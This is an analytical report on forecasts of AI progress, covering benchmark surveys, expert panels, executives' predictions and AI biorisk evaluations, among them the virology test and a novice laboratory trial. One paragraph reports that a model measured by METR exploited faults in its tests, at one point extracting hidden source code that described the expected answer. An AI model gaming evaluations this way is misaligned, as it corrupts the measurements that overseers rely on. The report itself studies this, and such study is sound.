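*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes Steinhardt's work as showing that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration by the second year. That summary is generous, because Steinhardt used different kinds of evidence in the two years. He explains that his poor opinion of experts in the first year came from informal hallway conversations, whereas in the second year he looked at written probabilities with a small amount of money attached. The researchers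 may simply have thought harder when asked for a number. If so, a developer's or professor's casual remark about next year's models is a poor guide to what the same person would predict in a formal forecast.

### A worried crowd forecasts 2025

The AI Digest survey tested people who follow AI closely. Of its 421 respondents, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. A few had strong track records as forecasters, such as Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who finished fourteenth. Respondents answered around the start of 2025, some before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised several records at once.

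| Benchmark | Task | Best score at the time (after o3) | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing reported faults in real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | extremely hard mathematics problems | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

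Epoch AI judged these forecasts mostly good. They also beat an assumption of no change, which individual tournament participants had failed to do. On all four benchmarks, the median forecast was closer to the result than the latest score available at the time. The gain was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and assuming no change from o3's score would have missed by 9. The gain was large on FrontierMath, where the median missed by less than one point and assuming no change would have missed by almost 17. The survey's largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 points too low.

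The results are less exact than their decimal places imply. The RE-Bench figure comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, in which case the forecast was too low. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the scores from the start and end of the year don't measure quite the same thing.

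Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The true value fell inside about 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld and 77% for FrontierMath. These shares are close to 80%, and they are the nearest thing to direct evidence of calibration on the pace of AI. But all 149 valid ranges for RE-Bench concern the same number, and most would have missed if it had come out very differently. The four benchmarks therefore amount to something like four tests rather than several hundred.

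Beliefs about the distant future made little difference here too. Respondents who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 made bolder forecasts than the others but scored about the same overall. The others' slight lead could be due to chance.

The AI Futures Project, which published the most dramatic public scenario, expected somewhat faster progress than occurred. Its *AI 2027* is a widely read story in which AI soon speeds up its own development and slips out of human control. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two staff members did worst on RE-Bench and another on SWE-bench Verified, each time because they had expected more progress. *AI 2027* predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that month that the best score was about 75%, and it had reached 80.9%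 by the end of the year.

Yet the same enthusiastic crowd greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. It expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% ranges contained that figure. Part of the error came from an outdated starting number in the survey, but even tripling the correct number would have given only about $19 billion. The crowd overestimated how many Americans would name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

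### The expert panel and a test that wore out

Few of the questions put to LEAP, the monthly expert panel, have come due, but on programming, AI progress quickly outpaced its experts' forecasts. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a benchmark of the same name, made up of problems from programming contests, the best model solved none of the hard ones. In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the record on those hard problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030.

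GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* took this as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. AI had reached the level forecast for 2030 about five years early.

A reader objected that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 33% means five. The four leading models had each solved one before then, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by AI systems. The objection is fair about the size of the advance, but it doesn't make the forecast right, because the forecast was about the best single model. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time. The chance that at least one model gets lucky is higher when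 several companies enter models, but luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The panel's other near-term question used the best-known chart of AI progress, produced by METR, an organization in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP asked respondents to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3.

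On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that this was already in the range of the experts' and superforecasters' predictions, with more than seven months to go. The record had doubled since April, and the superforecasters' median would be right only if it rose by just another 13% in the rest of the year. Their forecast was probably too low, but the final figure may be hard to determine.

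METR needs tasks that a model can't do to tell where its ability ends, and it has few left for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% success horizon at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. In the autumn of 2025, traders on the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025) could choose among six answers, from less than 6 hours to 24 hours or more, and had put about 62% of their money on less than 12. The central estimate suggests that most of them expected too little. But the plausible range overlaps all six answers, so even a completed measurement couldn't show with much confidence which traders had understood the pace.

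Cheating by models made progress even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to exploit faults in the tests. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In September, METR instead used five difficult tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

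LEAP also gives some reason to doubt that superforecasters will always predict slower progress than other groups. The median superforecaster expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the public in 2037. Since the summer of 2025, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as the experts had. They may have learned from underestimating the pace of progress before.

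### The panel's 23%

LEAP's most quoted result, the 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, is harder to use than its benchmark forecasts. The figure is the panelists' estimate of how many of their fellow panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030, not the probability of rapid progress. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

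A pseudonymous forum writer, titotal, showed why the difference matters. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it doesn't, she still expects 20% to say so, because some people will judge slower progress to be rapid. She should then expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%). So an expert who carefully answered the question as asked could write 36% while believing the chance is 23%, and another could write 23% while believing the chance is much lower. A footnote in the original report described another version of the question, which asked for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice.

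Nobody knows which version the panelists had in mind. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted that he had misread it. Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the problem, also complained that even the "slow" scenario assumed a lot of progress. It included robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, while Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. The question had no option for panelists who thought all three scenarios were too fast.

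The institute defended the question's design on the grounds that a panel's vote in 2030 can be counted, which allows the forecast to be scored, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "really" rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. Both points are reasonable, and titotal accepted that the rest of the report could stand. He proposed asking for the plain probability as well, even though nobody could score it. Until the institute does that, readers can't tell from the 23% how far the experts disagreed with the chief executives, though the panel predicted slow progress on other questions, which suggests that the disagreement was real.

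### Claims by Amodei, Musk and Marcus

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months. The period ended in September 2025, and jessicata graded the claim false "in the relevant sense". Readers disagreed about what that sense was. Counting every line written anywhere would mean little, because a simple script can produce endless code that no one needs. One reader thought Amodei must have meant something like 90% of economically useful code, since he was discussing jobs. Another cited an analysis that concluded the claim was untrue even at Anthropic.

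As worded, the forecast was wrong. How premature it was depends on whose code is counted and whether the measure is lines, finished changes or work saved, none of which Amodei specified. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a similar forecast. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own work on coding agents, and he specified that he didn't mean autocomplete. His forecast was better mainly because someone at Meta could check it, though it was also more modest.

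| Who | Claim | As worded | Error in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, head of xAI, in 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | mostly false, by jessicata's grading | too early, by an unknown amount |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code in three to six months | false | too early; depends on whose code counts |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher, in 2025 | models work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | probably right at 50% success on METR's tasks, probably wrong at 80% | some four months early at 50%; late at 80% |
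| Gary Marcus, 2025 | no single system solves more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | correct | none |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | home robots in 2026 will be "all demo and very little product" | due at the end of 2026 | not yet known |

Schrittwieser's forecast shows that a developer's claim can be bold and roughly right. METR's central estimate of the length of task a model can complete half the time passed eight hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, ahead of his deadline. But he gave no success rate, and a model that fails half of its day-long tasks can hardly be said to work alone. At an 80% success rate, the best model METR had listed by May could manage only tasks of about three hours.

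Marcus' forecast for 2025 was the most carefully built of the five. He specified the tasks, the number and the date, and left some room for error. jessicata thought AI could perhaps pass one task, a test of reading comprehension. A reader argued that Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also write 10,000 lines of faultless code from a plain description. Even if both were right, that would make two tasks, well short of the five needed to prove Marcus wrong. Marcus added that he wouldn't be shocked if no task had been reliably solved by then. Whether any had been depends on how strictly one defines "reliably".

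Marcus' success doesn't show that he would have beaten the other groups on their questions. He predicted that a demanding standard would remain unmet for one more year, while the AI Digest crowd predicted the size of a change. Comparing him with Amodei also requires assuming how confident each man was. If each was 90% sure, Marcus' Brier score is 0.01 and Amodei's is 0.81. If Amodei was only 60% sure, his score improves to 0.36. AI researcher Aidan McLau also scored 0.36, but his score requires no such assumption because he stated a probability. He wrongly gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous open mathematics problem, during 2025.

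jessicata found that the public predictions about 2025 in her collection mostly overestimated AI, while the formal forecasts by the tournament's participants and LEAP's experts mostly underestimated it. Selection probably explains part of the difference, but the subjects also differed. Organizers of forecasting contests like to ask about test scores, which anyone can look up, while executives talk about replacing programmers or outthinking every human. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as the optimists predict but useful only as fast as the doubters predict. Epoch AI mostly agrees, though the AI companies' revenue in 2025 is some evidence against this view, because it suggests that customers already found the models useful.

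In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam made the doubters' case with newer evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared METR's trend and the *AI 2027* scenario with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than the charts imply. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than either projection. Benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. His evidence leaves out most of Anthropic's work, because the company had not published figures in the same detail, and five months is a short time to establish a trend.

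The 50% horizon may be a better guide to danger than the 80% horizon when an attacker can retry. An employer needs a model that succeeds nearly every time, but someone attacking a computer network may be able to try again after each failure. A model that succeeds at half its attempts has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, provided the tries are independent and failure has no consequences for the attacker. The 80% horizon is the better guide to when a capability becomes dangerous if a failed attempt would alert the victim or ruin scarce materials.

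## Who foresaw AI passing tests of dangerous biological knowledge?

Biologists, biosecurity specialists and superforecasters mostly expected AI not to match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge until after 2030. An OpenAI model did so by April 2025. The superforecasters had also predicted success in mathematics contests too late, but this error matters more because the experts thought that passing the virology test would make a deadly epidemic several times as likely. Developers' forecasts were closer on timing, but they made them only shortly beforehand and judged the outcome themselves. Skeptics argued mainly that a high score doesn't show that anyone could build a weapon, and the scores haven't disproved that.

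### A test of failed experiments

SecureBio, an organization that works to prevent pandemics, developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with the Center for AI Safety. Each question describes a laboratory situation, often with an image, and the test-taker must say what went wrong or what the researcher should do next. SecureBio wanted to test the practical knowledge that researchers usually pick up from colleagues, whereas many earlier biology tests for AI covered academic facts.

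According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and the team dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

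Virologists averaged only 22.1% on questions matched to their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to them. The first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the results.

Experts got fewer than one in four questions right in their own field. The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than it had expected at identifying that consensus. It thinks the models do better because their training data contain the views of many specialists. In a few cases, models consistently gave answers that differed from the key, which made the team wonder how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. So o3's score measures how often it agreed with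 a small panel of virologists, and its advice might rescue failed experiments more or less often than the score suggests.

### Forecasts for after 2030

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Among other things, they forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT. This is harder than beating a typical virologist, because team members can pool their knowledge and should come closer to the consensus answers.

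The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most experts expected the capabilities it studied to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The median respondent expected AI to match the best human team on a test of dangerous biological knowledge after 2030. The researchers then gave human teams the test and found that o3 could already match the best one. A second capability, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably also arrived within months of the survey.

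A median date can be converted into a rough probability for 2025. If a forecaster in January 2025 thought there was a 50% chance of a match by the end of 2030, and that the yearly chance would stay constant until it happened, the implied chance for 2025 is 11%. That forecast would have a Brier score of 0.79 and a logarithmic penalty of 2.2, both far worse than for a forecast of 50%. A forecaster who expected a later date, or thought the yearly chance would grow as models improved, would have given 2025 a lower probability and scored worse.

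The institute recruited its experts for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity. Most had doctorates, and 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. But the question was at least as much about AI as about virology. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken its test whether they used language models in their work, all said no, although almost all expected large gains from a model that could match them. If the institute's experts were equally unfamiliar with the models, they had little basis for judging how close AI already was to matching virologists.

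SecureBio also didn't publish the models' scores until April 2025, so forecasters couldn't look up the current record as they could for a well-known mathematics benchmark. They may have underestimated both what AI could already do and how fast it would improve. The superforecasters' similar error suggests that general forecasting skill didn't make up for the missing scores. Both groups expected the match around 2030 or later, so the result doesn't favor either of them.

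### A risk estimate that nobody can score yet

The institute also asked for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system matched the top virology team in a test held in the first three months of 2026. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Although o3 had already met this condition, it does not follow that experts now put the risk at 1.5%, or that they have underestimated it by a factor of five.

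Neither forecast can be tested yet because 2028 hasn't happened, and even then a year without an epidemic would barely distinguish them. The logarithmic penalty would be 0.015 for a forecast of 1.5% and 0.003 for a forecast of 0.3%. At the usual 5% significance level, rejecting a yearly forecast of 1.5% would take 199 consecutive years without such an epidemic. An epidemic would favor the 1.5% forecast by five to one, but only if investigators could agree that humans had caused it.

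The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is even harder to check, because it compares two situations and only one of them can now occur. The 0.3% was an average over futures with and without a model passing the test early. Anyone who believed both numbers could have put the chance of an early pass at 20% at most, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. If that chance were 10%, the risk without an early pass would have to be about 0.17%, and passing would multiply the risk by nine. These are group medians, so perhaps no single expert held both views, but the calculation shows that "five times the risk" isn't a measured effect of passing the test.

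The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesize a living influenza virus. This was slightly lower than the estimate for a high score on a written test, even though widespread ability to make the virus would be far more dangerous. The difference may be noise, but it suggests that the estimates are only rough. Some experts may also have raised their estimates for the test because they took an early pass as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than they had thought.

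Safeguards make the forecasts harder to score later. If half of non-experts could make influenza, the median expert expected the risk to drop from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to get around the safety rules and the law also required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Developers have since adopted some of these model protections, so the absence of such an event in 2028 would not be clear evidence against the 1.5% forecast.

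A later survey gives a little evidence against the higher figure. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. By the time of the survey, o3 had long matched the top team, but the median forecast was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after the respondents learned the result of a laboratory trial with novices. The two surveys differed, and the later one also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, if specialists generally believed that passing the VCT multiplied the risk by five, the later median should have been higher.

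*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated a similar proportional increase under a stronger condition. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of attack planning also showed significant results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave similar ranges, with high uncertainty. Their agreement is not fully independent support, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run a survey for the report.

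### Guessing how OpenAI would rate its models

The AI Digest questions about OpenAI's risk levels in 2025 depended on the company's own rulings instead of an outside test. The table shows the median forecasts that Epoch AI reported, with the Brier score for each.

| Risk area | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
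| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | void | none |

The crowd's average Brier score over the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Its average logarithmic penalty is also slightly worse, at 0.72 against 0.69. Three questions are too few to show whether the crowd was well calibrated, and even the comparison with 50% is fragile. If OpenAI had kept persuasion in its framework, the crowd's average Brier score would have been 0.23 with the level left at medium, or 0.28 with it raised to high.

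The crowd's two correct forecasts came true quickly. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published on February 25, already rated that model medium in both cybersecurity and autonomy. A "high" rating in biology took longer and surprised more people. Many respondents argued that a model would struggle to develop a truly novel threat, and Epoch AI agrees that none seems to have done so. But a model could also reach "high" by giving enough help to people with basic training, and respondents didn't expect that either. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help with biology, the same mistake the institute's experts and superforecasters made.

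OpenAI had also revised its framework by the time it made the decision. Respondents forecast a category that included radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the July decision concerned only biology and chemistry. Counting it as a yes is reasonable, because the definition of "high" still concerned help for people with little training. But respondents were forecasting a rule that OpenAI could change halfway through the year.

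### What the companies actually ruled

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections it had designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. It called the step a "precautionary and provisional action" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

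In June, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the "high" level in biology, as Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. It warned that abilities useful for medical research could also help people with minimal expertise recreate known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "high" in biology and chemistry. The company called this decision precautionary in *ChatGPT agent*, a report published with the system, and wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the system could give a beginner real help in causing serious biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5* used nearly the same words about the company's next main model.

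Both companies had decided that they could no longer be confident their models couldn't turn a novice into a bioweapon maker, but neither had claimed that its model could. A company that applies safeguards whenever it sees at least a one-in-five chance of such an ability could follow its policy correctly even if the ability were absent in four cases out of five. A "yes" to whether OpenAI would raise the level therefore doesn't establish that the model was that dangerous.

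News coverage did not convey the distinction well. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that the company had used the classification because the model could potentially help a novice do severe harm. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a group that works on biosecurity, was closer to the original. It said OpenAI believed there was a risk of such help and was taking precautions, and added that, according to the company's own research, a successful attacker would probably have to keep asking questions for weeks or months.

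OpenAI's June forecast came true, but it was easy to make. The company made it about a month before the decision, which it controlled, and knew what its unreleased models could do. The AI Digest respondents had none of those advantages and forecast a year ahead. If OpenAI's "expects" meant 90%, its Brier score would be 0.01, but comparing that with the crowd's 0.49 as a measure of foresight would be misleading because OpenAI had inside information.

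### When the forecaster also decides the outcome

The objection that developers settle their own forecasts matters a good deal for the scores here. If OpenAI had judged the evidence from the same model too weak, the biology question would have resolved no. The crowd's Brier score on that question would have fallen from 0.49 to 0.09, and its average over the three questions would have fallen from 0.26, which is worse than guesswork, to 0.12, which is fairly good.

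Critics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger, but a high rating also costs companies money. In February 2025, OpenAI's rules still barred it from deploying any model rated above medium with safeguards in place. Ho and Berg think companies have reason to understate the danger, or to test too lightly, to avoid delaying a release. Suspicion that companies would do this probably lowered some of the AI Digest forecasts.

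Outsiders also find it hard to check a ruling from what the companies publish. Ho and Berg examined Anthropic's account of a trial in which people planned to acquire a biological weapon with and without the model's help. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline. That is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. The account didn't give the range of possible scores, so readers couldn't tell what the threshold meant.

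The VCT results counter part of the objection. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety wrote and ran the test, and models from three competing companies beat the typical virologist on it, so OpenAI and Anthropic had not invented the rise in biological knowledge. The order of events also counts against a simple story of hype, because OpenAI did not take an early chance to announce a danger. Outsiders had shown by April that o3 could match the top team, yet in June OpenAI still described the "high" level as one that upcoming models would reach.

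Self-interested rulings by developers don't explain why the forecasters were wrong, either. Outsiders, not developers, measured the result on the virology question, and experts and superforecasters still predicted the match years too late. AI Digest respondents could reasonably object to who judged the biology question, but the independent evidence suggests that they also expected too little of AI.

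The testers were independent of the companies, but they were not neutral about policy. SecureBio thinks that publicly available models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, and the Center for AI Safety has argued for similar limits. Their test can also confirm only that models have the knowledge. OpenAI's threshold concerns whether a novice could use that knowledge to cause severe harm, which the company still had to judge for itself.

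Self-reporting also leaves some companies with no record. Of the eight developers that Ho and Berg reviewed in June 2025, four (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they tested for biological risk. A forecast that depends on such a company's ruling might never resolve yes, whatever its models can do. Outside tests help here too, since xAI added safeguards to its systems as a result of the VCT study, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*.

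### Does a high score mean danger?

Most skeptics argued that passing these tests would matter less than people feared, rather than predicting that AI would fail them. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), published before o3 came out, points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain leading to an attack. It describes an early study in which three small groups of students without scientific training used language models to plan an attack. In a more careful experiment, researchers at the RAND Corporation randomly assigned 45 people to plan attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The plans made with a model did not score significantly higher. The experiment used older models and measured plans on paper.

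Ho and Berg describe two further objections. The first is that some laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people acquire only through practice and can't easily put into words. Even a written test designed to capture practical experience can't measure this. Ho and Berg accept the point but think skeptics may overstate it, since expert virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than the other obstacles. The second is that synthesizing a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. People who are more worried reply that many people already have access to one.

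Some tests are also easier to dismiss than others. ProtocolQA, another biology benchmark, tests whether models can find errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, but an attacker could read the correct version. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative because its questions come from real problems and the answers are hard to look up. But they conclude that the companies' tests don't provide strong evidence that AI lets amateurs develop biological weapons. They argue that a poor score would be good evidence of safety but a high score is ambiguous. They still think Anthropic was largely justified in activating its protections, because the tests made the danger plausible and nothing had ruled it out.

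The most alarmed interpretation came from people close to the test. In *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott claim that publicly available models with such skills increase biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They reason that only a few hundred people have trained in top virology programs, while hundreds of millions can use a chatbot. The argument works only if using the chatbot gives a person most of what a trained virologist has, which the skeptics deny. The institute's experts, who were worried themselves, expected the risk to rise about fivefold. Hendrycks and Hiscott concede that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise.

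They make a stronger point about companies' thresholds. Some company tests set the score that counts as concerning so high that a real virologist, who could certainly cause harm, might fall below it. Waiting for proof is also risky, because they estimate that safeguards can take months to build. Neither argument shows that o3 was dangerous, but both support acting before anyone can be sure.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) presents the Beam model's VCT result as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers used only the questions without images, on which human experts scored 21.1%, and reported that Beam was among the best models.

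o3's success proved wrong the forecasters who had expected an AI to succeed only after 2030. It doesn't count for or against the skeptics who had said that written tests prove little, since their claim was about what people can do in a laboratory. Anthropic and OpenAI both knew that laboratory evidence was missing when they made their rulings. Anthropic had funded longer studies of how laboratory skill affects the risk. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it was investing in trials of novices on harmless laboratory tasks and putting safeguards in place without waiting for the results.

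## Who foresaw how much AI would help novices in a laboratory?

Almost everyone who gave a number expected AI to help more than it did. In a randomized trial in the summer of 2025, 77 novices had the leading AI models and 76 had only the internet. Fewer than one in ten in either group completed the core laboratory tasks. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, though they too had expected AI to double the rate. Skeptics had said that written knowledge would not be enough, and the trial mostly supports them, but some novices failed because the AI gave them bad advice, not because they lacked manual skill. Dario Amodei's 2023 warning about biological attacks is harder to judge because nobody has published a similar trial with 2026 models.

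### What Amodei told the Senate

Amodei (2023), the chief executive of Anthropic, testified to a Senate subcommittee on July 25, 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he asked the senators to concentrate on dangers two to three years away. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying the steps in causing biological harm that require knowledge nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. Models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless appropriate guardrails and mitigations were put in place.

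He added that, without adequate safeguards, this could greatly increase the number of people technically capable of a large-scale biological attack. He gave no probability for this and did not say that anyone would carry out such an attack.

In Amodei's written testimony, the danger depended on the industry's controls being absent, but such qualifications began to disappear the same day. According to the Tech Policy Press transcript, he omitted the condition when he spoke, saying that AI would enable "many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks", though he mentioned Anthropic's own precautions shortly afterward. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had already said that some witnesses expected severe biological dangers in two years. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported a prediction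 that malicious actors could bypass the industry's controls and use AI to help develop such weapons within two or three years.

The two years ended in July 2025 and the three years in July 2026.

### The argument from hands-on skill

Skeptics replied within months. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (November 15, 2023) quoted Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the Soviet and American biological weapons programs. She said each stage of making such a weapon takes different, highly trained people, and AI can't reproduce the practical wisdom they gain in a laboratory, which researchers call tacit knowledge. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out that even after years of study, virologists couldn't reliably predict how a new strain of COVID-19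 would affect people. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists thought an AI tool trained for biology might be riskier than a chatbot, but the physical work would remain very difficult.

In the same article, Rocco Casagrande disagreed. Anthropic had hired his company, Gryphon Scientific, which spent more than 150 hours testing Anthropic's chatbot for harmful biological information. He had found language models far better at science than he expected. But the tests covered what a model could write, so they didn't show whether it could help someone do laboratory work.

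Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* makes the skeptics' case most fully. When a Soviet institute sent its anthrax weapon to a factory in Kazakhstan for production, the staff there had samples and extensive written instructions but took five years to make it. They filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them, and then spent three more years adapting the process to the site. Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that export controls make materials an obstacle, because a covert program has to combine supplies and equipment that come from different sources and may not work together.

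The Soviet case shows that even professionals with good written instructions can fail. It is weaker evidence about AI, for two reasons. A chatbot can answer questions and suggest why an experiment failed, and the Soviet factory was producing a weapon, which is much harder than making a small quantity of a virus. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley responds to the first point that a novice can't tell when the chatbot is wrong.

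SecureBio, whose virology test AI had already passed, disagreed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. The disagreement is therefore about how hard those basic skills are for a beginner, which a trial can measure.

### 153 novices and a stocked laboratory

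*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June 26 to August 22, 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience with the main techniques. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The AI group could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous answers turned off. The other group had the internet with AI tools blocked.

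The five tasks used harmless materials to imitate parts of the process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant supplies. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group had produced each sample. The main measure was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

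| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
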